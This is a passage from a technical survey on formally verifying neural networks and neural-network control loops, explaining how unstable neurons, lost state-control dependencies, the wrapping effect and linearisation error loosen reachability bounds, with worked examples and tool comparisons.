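The number of unstable neurons also depends on how the network was trained. Ordinary training reduces a network's error on the training examples, while certified training reduces a guaranteed upper limit on the error over a whole region around each example. Loose bounds raise that limit, so certified training favours networks whose bounds are tight.

The two small convolutional networks in the table have the same architecture, but the one with certified training has 121 unstable neurons and the other has 546. Verification took 3.5 seconds for the first network and 136 seconds for the second. The first network misclassified 1.9 percent of ordinary test images, about twice as many as the second.

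Xiao and colleagues directly discouraged unstable neurons during training by adding a penalty of −tanh(1 + lu) for each neuron, where l and u are the bounds on its input. An unstable neuron has bounds with opposite signs, so lu is negative and the penalty is higher. In one comparison of digit classifiers, a network trained with the penalty had 16 percent as many unstable neurons as one trained without it and was 65 times faster to verify. Its test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

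The penalty reduced ordinary accuracy more on a harder task. For colour photographs with ε = 8/255, it raised the share of images with a robustness proof from 7 to 20 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 51 to 40 percent.

Certified training can largely offset the effect of a bigger input region. Tjeng and colleagues tested four copies of the small convolutional network, each at the ε it was trained for. At ε values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the copies averaged 121, 116, 151 and 173 unstable neurons. The number rose by only about 40 percent while the region became four times as wide. But the error on ordinary images rose from 1.9 to 26 percent. The benefit also depends on staying within the region used in training. In the network trained for 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rose sharply once ε passed 0.102.

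Without this kind of training, CROWN's bounds alone may prove almost nothing. Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained only adversarially. CROWN proved robustness for 1 percent of the images, while β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5 percent. No verifier could have exceeded 76.5 percent, because an attack had already succeeded on the rest.

Several competition networks were trained this way. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark and used CROWN in training its networks. They then removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average for those networks. Even so, the results aren't good evidence that a verifier could handle an arbitrary network of the same size. VGGNet16's architecture dates from 2014, and the small input regions are probably the main reason its queries could be proved. This is an inference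 from how the queries were built, and confirming it would require a count of the unstable neurons.

### Functions that never become linear

A small input region does not always make a query easy. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the queries about the competition's small vision transformers unanswered, even though their inputs could change by only 1/255 of the brightness range. The benchmark's proposers had already simplified these networks to two or three layers each.

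Part of the reason is that attention can't be broken into linear pieces. It multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input, and it uses softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

The product of two numbers a and b, each between −1 and 1, illustrates the problem. Any flat plane that stays above the product must be at least 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where ab = 1. The plane must therefore also be at least 1 at the centre, halfway between them, where the product is 0. If we split the region at a = 0 and keep the half where a is positive, the same argument with the corners (1, 1) and (0, −1) shows that the error at their midpoint is still at least 0.5.

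A single split makes a ReLU exactly linear, but splitting a product only reduces its error. A verifier may therefore need many splits for each product, and it cannot treat any product as exact from the start, as it can a stable neuron. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have the same problem, although each has only one input. α,β-CROWN can split functions like these, which probably helped it with the transformer queries it did answer.

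Verifiers can sometimes handle transformers. The cGAN benchmark includes models with vision transformers, and three tools answered all of its queries. The models have only five inputs, each confined to a small range, so a verifier can also make progress by splitting the input region.

### Small networks with wide input ranges

The explanation can also be tested on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, which have only 300 neurons each but are checked over wide ranges of their five inputs. One property written by Katz and colleagues covers every distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft, whatever direction it comes from. Many neurons can switch on or off within such a region.

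The standard benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, making 186 queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, nnenum and NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, each answered all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found a violation in the other 47.

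Splitting the input region is practical with only five inputs, because halving every range gives just 32 smaller boxes. Fewer neurons are unstable within each box, and those that remain unstable add less error. PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and answered 185 of the queries. α,β-CROWN can split either inputs or neurons.

Some good tools still fail on other small networks. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a benchmark of networks that encode logic puzzles, with at most 35,000 parameters and up to 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA proved all 50 of the queries whose property holds, but PyRAT and nnenum proved only nine each. Yet both had proved most of the properties of VGGNet16, which has at least 4,000 times as many parameters.

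Controllers are more like the ACAS Xu networks than like image classifiers, because they have few inputs and a useful safety proof has to cover a wide range of starting states. The ACAS Xu results show that verifiers can now handle one pass through a network of this size, even over a large input region, at least when they only need to check the output against a fixed condition. So large input regions alone can't explain why closed loops with controllers of similar size remain hard to verify.

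## How bounds lose the link between state and control

The ACAS Xu queries compare a network's output with a fixed condition, so a verifier doesn't need to track which input produced which output. In a closed loop, the output acts on the same state that produced it. A verifier that bounds the state and the output separately loses the link between them, and its results can become useless even when its bounds on the network are exact.

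### The dependency problem

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and we want to bound x − x. The answer is 0, but interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2 because it subtracts one range from another and ignores that both are ranges of the same number. Bounds become loose in this way whenever a method treats two linked quantities as independent, which is called the dependency problem.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) preserve the link between state and control by giving each unknown its own symbol. If s₁ and s₂ each stand for some number between −1 and 1, then s₁ − s₁ cancels to 0, while s₁ − s₂ ranges from −2 to 2. Two quantities that share a symbol stay linked as long as the computation keeps that symbol.

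The dependency problem also occurs inside a single network, where it made the interval arithmetic bounds loose in the earlier two-neuron example. Feedback makes it worse, because a controller stabilises a plant by making the control value depend on the state. A method that drops this dependence leaves the controller's stabilising effect out of its computation.

### A stable loop with an exploding bound

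Take the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), which doubles its state at every step if nobody controls it. The controller is u = −1.5x, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly:

N(x) = 1.5·max(0, −x) − 1.5·max(0, x)

Together they give x(k+1) = 2x(k) − 1.5x(k) = 0.5x(k), so the true loop halves the state at each step. Now suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and a verifier bounds the control separately:

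1. The network's output lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is exact.
2. The term 2x lies between −2 and 2, which is also exact.
3. Their sum lies between −3.5 and 3.5.

The true range of the next state is −0.5 to 0.5. To reach 3.5, the plant would need x = 1 and u = 1.5 together, but the network outputs −1.5 when x = 1. The bounds allow impossible pairs like this at every later step too, so the computed width grows by a factor of 3.5 each time.

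| Step | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±3.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±12.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±42.9 |
| 10 | ±0.00098 | ±275,855 |

After ten steps the true width has shrunk 1,024-fold and the computed width has grown about 276,000-fold.

A better network verifier would not help, because the range for the control was already exact. The controller u = +1.5x has the same output range and does multiply the state by 3.5 at every step, so the computed sets are correct for that controller. The range alone is not enough to distinguish the two controllers. With no controller, the width would only double at each step, so this analysis makes a stabilising controller look worse than none. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe the approach as essentially treating the controller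 as an adversary.

Losing the link does little harm if the plant is stable enough by itself. For x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.1u(k) with u = −x, each step multiplies the true width by 0.4 and the computed width by 0.6. Short control steps also limit the harm, because the control has little time to act. For x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k) with the same controller, the factors are 0.9 and 1.1. The computed width is only 2.6 times the original after ten steps, but it reaches 117 times after 50.

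### Enclosing a range and enclosing a function

*POLAR* distinguishes two kinds of enclosure that a verifier can compute for a controller N. A range enclosure is a set that contains N(x) for every x in the input set. A functional enclosure is a simpler function p and an error interval I such that N(x) lies in p(x) + I for each x separately. We can always get a range from a functional enclosure by finding the largest and smallest values of p and adding I, but we can't recover p from the range.

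A robustness query needs only the range of the network's outputs. To prove that every image in a set keeps the label 7, the verifier only has to show that the smallest lead of 7's score over the other scores is positive. It doesn't matter which image has the smallest lead, because the rest of the proof doesn't use the image. In a closed loop, the plant's equation combines the network's output (the control) with its input (the state), so the verifier needs the control as a function of the state.

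Open-loop tools already compute much of what is needed, because CROWN's bounds are linear functions of the input until its last step turns them into numbers. A closed-loop method can keep the functions. In the scalar example, both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1. The upper line for each is 0.5z + 0.5, and the lower line is αz for any α from 0 to 1. Carrying these lines back to the state gives

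u = −(0.75 + 1.5α)x ± 0.75

and so the next state is (1.25 − 1.5α)x ± 0.75. The table shows the effect of different slopes.

| Enclosure of the control | Range it implies for u | Next state | Width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range only | ±1.5 | ±3.5 | 276,000 times the original |
| Lines with α = 0 | ±1.5 | ±2 | 1,024 times |
| Lines with α = 1/2 | ±2.25 | ±1.25 | 9.3 times |
| Lines with α = 5/6 | ±2.75 | ±0.75 | 0.056 times |
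| Exact function | ±1.5 | ±0.5 | 0.001 times |

With α = 0, the lines give the exact range of the control but make the loop look unstable. With α = 5/6, they give a range almost twice as wide, yet they are the only lines in the table that prove the state shrinks. The tightest bounds on the network alone are therefore not the best ones for the loop, and a verifier should account for the plant when choosing its slopes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a natural way to do this: treat the plant and the controller as one computation and bound the next state directly.

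### Linear bounds joined to Taylor models

Closed-loop CROWN, built by Everett and colleagues, is one of the simpler methods that keep the link between state and control. For each side of the next reachable set, it picks whichever of the two lines bounding the control pushes the plant further in that direction. It then substitutes that line into the plant's equation and maximises over the current states. For a linear plant and a box of states, a formula gives this maximum directly, so the method needs little extra computation. Everett and colleagues observe that applying both extremes of the control at every state, as earlier methods did, gives needlessly loose bounds except in contrived cases.

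The method keeps the link only within a step, because it then encloses the next states in a box or a polytope that does not record which starting state led to which point. Trapiello and colleagues identify this enclosure as the source of the lost dependencies. In the scalar example it makes the bounds no looser, but with several state variables it can discard relations such as "the car is further ahead only if it is also faster". Unrolling several steps into one network can keep such relations for longer.

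Sasaki and colleagues describe how CROWN-Reach extends the link back to the starting state by combining CROWN's lines with Taylor models. The Taylor model gives the current state in terms of the starting state, and CROWN's lines give the control in terms of the current state. Substituting the first into the second puts the control in terms of the starting state too, so terms in the plant's equation can cancel, as 2x and −1.5x partly do in the example.

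A linear link discards the network's curvature, meaning everything that a straight line cannot follow. The error term accounts for this curvature, and it was ±0.75 in the example but would be zero if both neurons were stable. The computation grows with the network roughly as it does in open-loop verification, since the bound propagation is the same. The Taylor models for the plant run on ordinary processors, and the computation they need depends mainly on the plant. Keeping a linear link is therefore practical even for a large controller, although the error term may still be too wide to prove anything.

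Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, explain why they also preferred this combination to sending Taylor models through the network. Linear Taylor models move forwards one layer at a time, and each layer's approximation ignores the later layers, so errors build up. Higher-order models are tighter but require too much computation for large networks. CROWN works backwards from the output, so it takes the later layers into account. Their tool also limits the size of its Taylor models by storing on the order of n² numbers for n state variables, rather than the n³ that full quadratic models would need. They tested the tool on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

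### Replacing the network with a polynomial

A polynomial can follow a bend in the network's output that a straight line cannot. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) used this idea in Sherlock, an early closed-loop tool. Sherlock samples the inputs and outputs of the whole network, fits a polynomial to them, and solves an optimisation problem to get a guaranteed bound on the polynomial's error. It then combines the polynomial with a Taylor model of the plant.

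This preserves a nonlinear link between state and control, but covering the input space with samples takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. *POLAR* puts the practical limit at a few input dimensions. Sherlock must also repeat the analysis for each network output. When Schilling and colleagues tested it on a double pendulum with two control outputs, its sets diverged after seven control steps, even when they cut each starting range into 30,000 pieces.

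In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues instead pass a Taylor model through the network neuron by neuron, which requires no samples. At each neuron, they replace the activation function with a short Taylor series and add the error of that series to the remainder. The polynomial preserves the link to the starting state, but the remainder is an interval with no link to anything, and it can grow from layer to layer.

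Verisig 2.0 slows this growth in two ways. Preconditioning rotates the set so that its main directions line up with the axes, which reduces the loss when the tool bounds it with a box. Shrink wrapping replaces a Taylor model with a large remainder by a slightly bigger one with no remainder. The new model contains all the old states, and the tool can carry it forward symbolically. Ivanov and colleagues applied shrink wrapping in their tests whenever the remainder exceeded both 0.000001 and 1 percent of the total range.

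They also measured the effect of network size on mountain car, where a car has to get up a hill. Going from two layers of 16 neurons to two layers of 200 gave the network about 120 times as many parameters and raised the time on one processor core 83-fold, from 52 to 4,311 seconds. The larger network also had a much larger remainder. Still, the proof succeeded for a controller with about 41,000 parameters, over four times as many as in the competition's quadrotor.

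### Taylor models for ReLU networks

Verisig 2.0 works only with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because it uses Taylor series, which require derivatives, and the ReLU has no derivative at its corner. POLAR instead uses Bernstein polynomials, which approximate a function from its values at evenly spaced points. For a ReLU with input z between −1 and 1, the second-order Bernstein polynomial is 0.25(z + 1)². This parabola meets the ReLU at both ends and lies at most 0.25 above it, at z = 0. Lowering it by 0.125 leaves an error of ±0.125. The straight-line approximation 0.5z + 0.25 has an error of ±0.25 over the same range.

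In the scalar example, the parabolas for the two neurons contain the same x² term with opposite signs. These terms cancel, which leaves u = −1.5x ± 0.375, so the next state lies between −0.875 and 0.875. The computed set now shrinks at every step without slope tuning.

For smooth activations, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron and keeps the one with the smaller remainder. It also stores remainders symbolically, keeping each error together with the weights that act on it. Suppose an error between −1 and 1 reaches two neurons, and the next layer subtracts one result from the other. Turning each copy of the error into an interval before subtracting would give −2 to 2, which is the dependency problem again, this time among the errors. With symbolic remainders, the two copies cancel, but the work grows with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion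 to it.

For a quadrotor with a sigmoid controller of three layers of 64 neurons, symbolic remainders reduced the final remainder for one state variable from 0.0016 to 0.00019, with fourth-order polynomials and a starting radius of 0.1. The run also took 304 seconds instead of 431, because smaller sets made the rest of the analysis faster. At a starting radius of 0.4, only the combination of symbolic remainders, Bernstein polynomials and fourth-order models completed all 50 steps.

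In the same experiments, *POLAR* reports proofs at a starting radius of 0.05 for every controller tried, with two to five layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer. A controller with five layers of 200 neurons would have about 164,000 parameters. With the three-layer controller, widening the starting radius from 0.05 to 0.4 raised the time from 270 to 1,271 seconds, because the tool needs more polynomial terms to track how later states depend on the starting state. These results are further evidence that the number of parameters isn't what made the competition's quadrotor hard to verify. *POLAR-Express* (2023), which presents the tool's successor, reports tighter sets and faster proofs than six other tools.

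### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. Unlike in an ordinary zonotope, several generators can share the same multiplier, and that multiplier can be squared or multiplied by others. Kochdumper and colleagues call these shared multipliers dependent factors. The set can also have independent factors, which each affect only one generator. If the state in the scalar example is a dependent factor a, the control is −1.5a plus independent errors, and the plant's equation combines 2a with −1.5a exactly.

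CORA approximates each neuron by a quadratic function. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, one of its formulas gives the same parabola as POLAR's. That formula becomes less accurate when the input range lies mostly on one side of zero. Polynomial zonotopes can represent the result of any polynomial exactly, so the only new error at each neuron comes from the approximation. CORA adds this error to the set as an independent part.

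The representation grows at every layer. Squaring a sum of 10 terms produces up to 55 different products, squaring a sum of 55 produces up to 1,540, and a third squaring produces over a million. CORA can merge duplicate terms, but in a deep network it also has to reduce the set by replacing less important terms with independent ones, and each replacement loses part of the link. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest using straight-line approximations for deep networks instead, because these don't add dependent terms. A larger network therefore either uses more memory or weakens the link.

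### Converting between zonotopes and Taylor models

JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, so it has to convert between them at every control step. Schilling and colleagues designed a conversion that keeps the linear part of a Taylor model and puts everything else into a box. In their example, the two state variables are

p₁ = 0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7

p₂ = 0.6x₂² + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.2

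where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The squared terms range from 0 to 0.6, so the conversion replaces each with 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope then has its centre at (2, 1.5). It has two generators for the linear terms, (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8), and two for the boxed part, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). Converting it back gives p₁ = 2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3. The linear relation between the variables survives, but the fact that the curved part of p₁ depends on x₁ is gone.

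JuliaReach reduces this loss by keeping the original Taylor model of the state and converting only the network's control outputs. Schilling and colleagues write that this preserves most dependencies between control steps. Trapiello and colleagues agree that the conversions preserve linear relations, but they say the conversions lose the dependence of the controller's output on its input. If so, the method would not keep the bounds tight in the scalar example, however accurate its zonotopes were. It could still work well on plants where the control has only a small effect within each step.

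The method's main advantage is that it treats the two analyses almost as black boxes, so it can use any zonotope method for the network and scales with network size as well as that method does. The results against Sherlock were mixed. On the unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach took 93 seconds and Sherlock took 526, although JuliaReach had to split the starting set into 24 pieces and Sherlock did not. On a version of TORA with three layers of 100 neurons, JuliaReach needed heavy splitting and took 2,040 seconds, while Sherlock took 30. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to coarse zonotopes.

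### Comparisons with tools that pass on only a range

The usual example of range-based analysis in these papers is an earlier version of NNV, which bounded the network's outputs and passed the resulting set to a separate analysis of the plant. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) observe in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* that two such analyses can each be tight alone but give a loose result together after a few control steps.

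Ivanov and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0 and NNV on 13 combinations of a plant and a controller. Verisig 2.0 proved 12 of the properties and NNV proved none. On the quadrotor in *POLAR*, NNV ran out of memory during the first of 50 steps, while POLAR finished in 1,271 seconds. On an attitude control problem, NNV split the state space extensively but ran out of memory after 25 of 30 steps. POLAR covered all 30 in about 200 seconds.

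These results don't isolate the effect of the lost link. All the controllers used sigmoid or tanh activations, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute NNV's failures mostly to its optimisation for ReLU networks. The unicycle is a better test because its controller uses ReLUs. NNV ran out of memory there too, and Schilling and colleagues found that its sets quickly lost precision, which they attribute to the dependencies it drops. JuliaReach and Sherlock completed the analysis.

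A functional enclosure can also lose the link between state and control. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to compute the first three steps of the quadrotor, and at the fourth step its remainder for the control values reached 10¹⁵. When the remainder is that much larger than the polynomial, a Taylor model is little better than a plain interval.

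## How errors grow over repeated steps of controller and plant

Even a verifier that keeps the link between state and control leaves some error at each control step. In the scalar example, POLAR's parabolas left an error of ±0.375 in the control value. Such an error arises only once in an open-loop query. In a closed loop, each step starts from the set computed in the previous step, so the analysis carries the error forward along with the real states.

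### The error recurrence

Let e(k) be the distance by which the computed set extends beyond the true reachable set after k control steps. In the next step, the analysis multiplies this excess by some growth factor L. It also adds a new error of at most d, which comes from approximating the network, the plant and the shape of the set. So

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + d

If the starting set is exact, the bound is d after one step, Ld + d after two and L²d + Ld + d after three. Summing this series gives

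e(k) ≤ d·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

for any L other than 1, and kd when L is 1. The table shows the result for d = 0.001.

| Growth factor L | Error after 50 steps | Error after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1.01 | 0.064 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds d/(1 − L) = 0.01, however long the horizon. With L = 1.1, the error bound exceeds many safety margins after 50 steps and is too large to be useful after 500.

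Better network analysis reduces d. Cutting d to a tenth divides every error in the table by ten, but with L = 1.1 the error grows tenfold again in about 24 steps. A tighter network verifier therefore adds only a fixed number of steps to the horizon, and much longer horizons require a lower L.

*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) derives a limit on the growth factor for a given number of steps. If the acceptable error is 1,000 times the error made in the first step, the factor can be at most about 1.15 for 50 steps and 1.014 for 500. Even if the only errors were rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, a factor above 1.08 would push the total error past 1 within 500 steps.

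A long horizon isn't a problem when errors don't grow. Neumaier reports a test of AWA, Rudolf Lohner's program for enclosing the solutions of differential equations, on a stable linear system with two variables. The bounds stayed the same from about time 5 until time 1,000, which is 16,000 steps, and were never wider than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in that period.

### Growth that comes from the analysis

L describes the computed bounds, so it can exceed 1 even when the loop is stable. Bounding the control separately from the state gave L = 3.5 for a loop that halves its state at every step. But L can exceed 1 even if the verifier has an exact description of the controller's function.

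Suppose a cart has position p and velocity v, and its controller computes u = −p − v, which takes only two ReLU neurons. With control steps of 0.1 seconds, a simple model of the loop is

p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1u(k) = −0.1p(k) + 0.9v(k)

The cart spirals in towards rest at the origin, and its distance from the origin shrinks by about 5 percent per step on average. If a tool stores the possible states as a box, with p between −P and P and v between −V and V, the new bounds are P + 0.1V for the position and 0.1P + 0.9V for the velocity. The minus sign disappears because the box includes states that combine the worst position with the worst velocity. These bounds soon grow by about 6 percent per step. If both ranges start out equally wide, after 50 steps the true states have shrunk to less than a fifth of their original range, while the box has grown about 20-fold. After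 500 steps the box has grown by a factor of about 10¹³.

*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general rule for a system that multiplies its state by a matrix A at every step. The true states converge if the spectral radius of A, the long-run factor by which each multiplication scales a vector, is below 1. The growth of the boxes depends on the spectral radius of |A|, which is A with its minus signs removed. For the cart, the first factor is 0.954 and the second is 1.062, so the true states converge while the boxes grow. In a more extreme example from Neumaier, the true states double at each step and the boxes grow tenfold.

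Stabilising controllers usually work through negative terms like the −0.1p above, so this problem is likely to be common in closed loops. A plant whose matrix has no negative entries does not have this problem by itself, but adding a controller can introduce them.

Everett and colleagues compared methods for analysing the same controller on a double integrator, a plant much like the cart. A method that bounded the network and the plant separately had a final error of 654,556, while their own method, which bounded them together, had an error of 1,590. Both used CROWN for the network and took about 0.02 seconds. A third method, based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, reduced the error to 207 but took 43 seconds.

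### The wrapping effect

The cart's box grows because a box cannot represent a relation between position and velocity. Enclosing a rotated or bent set in a simpler shape adds states that were not in the set, and the growth from doing this at every step is called the wrapping effect.

The standard example comes from Ramon Moore, a founder of interval arithmetic. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses a version with the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x, which rotate every state around the origin at a constant distance. The starting set is a square of width 0.1. After a turn of 45 degrees the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. A tool that draws a new box after every 45 degrees, each around the rotated previous box, draws eight in a full revolution. The width grows by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16, from 0.1 to 1.6, while the true square returns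 to its original position and size.

Shorter steps make this worse. A turn through an angle α widens the box by a factor of cos α + sin α, which gives the following growth per revolution.

| Angle per step | Steps per revolution | Growth per revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 |
| 30° | 12 | 42 |
| 10° | 36 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 480 |
| Approaching 0° | Unlimited | 535 |

A quarter turn causes no growth because the rotated square is upright again. For very small angles the factor is close to 1 + α, and multiplying these factors over a full revolution gives e^(2π), or about 535. *Simultaneously Dissipative Operators And The Infinitesimal Moore Effect In Interval Spaces* studies this kind of growth, which persists however small the step. It occurs even if the tool solves the equations exactly within each step, so a more accurate solver can't remove it.

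### Zonotopes and the cost of keeping every error

A zonotope avoids wrapping under linear maps because a tool can apply a matrix to it exactly, by multiplying the centre and each generator by that matrix. In Moore's example, the square has the generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). A turn of 45 degrees changes them to about (0.035, −0.035) and (0.035, 0.035), and after eight turns they return to their original values.

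One of the competition benchmarks, TORA, is close to Moore's example. A spring holds the cart, and apart from a small term for the rotating weight, the cart's position and velocity follow Moore's equations. The version with a ReLU controller runs for 20 seconds, or about three revolutions. The starting ranges for position and velocity are 0.1 wide, and both must stay between −2 and 2. Enclosing the states in a box once per control step would widen these ranges about 640-fold, to 64. Yet Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the states stay within the bounds. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach first split the starting set into 12 and 240 pieces, but boxes around pieces of that size would still have grown far too wide. The tools' richer set representations must have prevented most of the wrapping.

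Every new error needs its own generator. The analysis replaces an unstable ReLU with a linear function plus an error, which adds one generator. A sigmoid or tanh neuron adds one whenever its input can vary, because neither function is exactly linear. A nonlinear plant can add another for each state variable. The quadrotor has 192 sigmoid neurons and 12 state variables, so keeping every error separate would add 204 generators per control step, or 10,200 over the 50 steps.

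An ordinary zonotope of that size is still manageable, but richer sets become much harder to handle. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can represent both branches of a ReLU exactly because some of their multipliers can only be −1 or 1. The size of the set grows in proportion to the total number of unstable ReLUs over all steps, and answering questions about it requires searching over combinations of the two-valued multipliers. A second version of the method therefore replaces some of the ReLUs with triangles to keep the set below a chosen size.

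Tools for ordinary zonotopes control the size by order reduction, which keeps the most important generators and encloses the rest in a box. This brings back some of the wrapping. Suppose a tool removes the generators (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3), which form a square standing on one corner. The box that replaces them has generators (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) and twice the area, as in Moore's example.

The loss is usually small because tools remove short generators. But a loss proportional to the set's size increases L, whereas a fixed loss increases only d. If each reduction widened the set by 1 percent, 500 reductions would widen it about 145-fold.

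### Wrapping in Taylor models

Taylor models have a similar weakness. Their polynomial part can follow rotations and bends, but their remainder is a box and grows like any other box. Neumaier therefore rejects an earlier claim that Taylor models practically eliminate the wrapping effect, and concludes that they need another technique to control it.

One such technique is shrink wrapping, which Verisig 2.0 uses to absorb the remainder into a larger polynomial part. The tool calculates how much to enlarge the polynomial's input box by multiplying the remainder by the inverse of the matrix of linear coefficients. This works badly if the set is long and thin. For example, suppose the generators are (1, 1) and (1, 1.02), which point in almost the same direction. To absorb an error of ±0.001 in each variable, the tool has to lengthen both generators by about 10 percent, which extends the set by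 about 0.2 on each side, or 200 times the error.

According to Neumaier, sets are likely to cause this problem when a system contracts or expands much faster in some directions than in others. Many controlled systems probably do this. A drone, for example, corrects its tilt much faster than its position. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* adds that the error of shrink wrapping rises sharply with the number of dimensions. Its controllers compute their outputs by gradient descent, which adds many digital variables to the physical state. As a solution, the paper proposes shrink-wrapping the physical and digital variables separately.

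Shrink wrapping can also be very effective. Neumaier describes Kyoko Makino's comparison of tuned versions of AWA and COSY-VI on the orbit of an asteroid. COSY-VI, which combines Taylor models with shrink wrapping, overestimated the set about 1,000 times less per revolution than AWA but took about 60 times as long. AWA completed only about three revolutions. Neither computation involved a neural network, so errors can build up over time even with the plant alone.

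### Following the plant between control steps

So far the plant has moved in single jumps, but a tool has to enclose its whole path between control readings, because the plant might enter an unsafe state and leave it again before the next reading. The usual enclosure is a flowpipe, a chain of sets that each cover a short interval of time. For each interval, a Taylor-model tool does the following:

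1. Find a rough set that the plant cannot leave during the interval.
2. Approximate the plant's motion by a polynomial in time and the starting state.
3. Use the rough set to bound everything the polynomial omits, and put this into the remainder.
4. Evaluate the result at the end of the interval, which gives the starting set for the next one.

Shen and Chou's method first bounds the controller's output with CROWN. It then adds the control value to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero, computes the flowpipe up to the next reading and bounds the controller's output again. Each control step may contain several flowpipe intervals, so the analysis can lose accuracy more times than there are control steps.

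Some of the growth comes from the system's own dynamics, and no choice of set can remove it. Neumaier tested this with a two-variable system whose states always follow closed orbits but which has an unstable point. Near that point, the distance between neighbouring trajectories, and any error with it, can double about every 0.46 time units. AWA kept its error below 0.01 for about 20 periods when the orbit began 2⁻⁸ from the point, but for only about one period when it began 2⁻¹⁶ away, where the state stays near the point for longer.

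### Linearisation error

Many tools approximate a nonlinear plant by a linear function around a central state and add a bound on the difference, the linearisation error. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, write this error as ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the displacement from the central state and H is a matrix of second derivatives, which measure how sharply the plant's dynamics curve. Since δ appears twice, doubling the width of the set of possible states roughly quadruples the error.

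The computed bound on the linearisation error is often looser than the true error. For the function x², the error is δ², which lies between 0 and r² if δ lies between −r and r. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two copies of δ as independent and gives −r² to r², which is twice as wide. Fang and colleagues avoid this and also evaluate each second derivative over only part of the set. They prove that their bound is never looser than the usual ones. Their method handles systems with up to 168 state variables, but it also designs the feedback policy and can favour trajectories with small linearisation errors, whereas in verification the controller is already fixed.

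In a closed loop, the error widens the set, and the wider set has a larger error at the next step. Suppose the linear part of a loop shrinks the computed radius w by 10 percent per step and the linearisation error adds w²:

w(k+1) = 0.9w(k) + w(k)²

At w = 0.1 the two effects cancel exactly. Below that the set shrinks, and above it the set grows without limit.

| Starting radius | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps |
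|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| 0.11 | 0.130 | 0.234 | About 1,300 |

This may be why tools often succeed on a reduced starting set and fail completely on the full one, as JuliaReach did on the quadrotor. Neumaier mentions a related proof by Eijgenraam for differential equations without a controller. It shows that a method like AWA, with exact arithmetic, can enclose the solutions over any fixed length of time if the starting set is small enough for that length.

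A higher-order Taylor model reduces the linearisation error by including curvature in its polynomial, but it takes more memory and time. A polynomial of order q in n variables has up to (n + q)!/(n!·q!) terms. With 12 variables, the limit is 13 terms at order 1, 91 at order 2, 455 at order 3 and 1,820 at order 4. A 12-variable state needs one polynomial for each component, so at order 3 the tool may have to store 5,460 coefficients. Many of these coefficients can be zero, and a starting set that varies in only six dimensions, like the quadrotor's, could need as few as 84 terms per component.

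In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach used polynomials of order 1 in the state variables for every continuous-time benchmark it attempted. Using order 1 saves a lot of computation but puts all the curvature into the remainder. The low order may have contributed to JuliaReach's failure on the quadrotor, since POLAR needed order 4 to complete all 50 steps from an equally large starting set.

### CartPole

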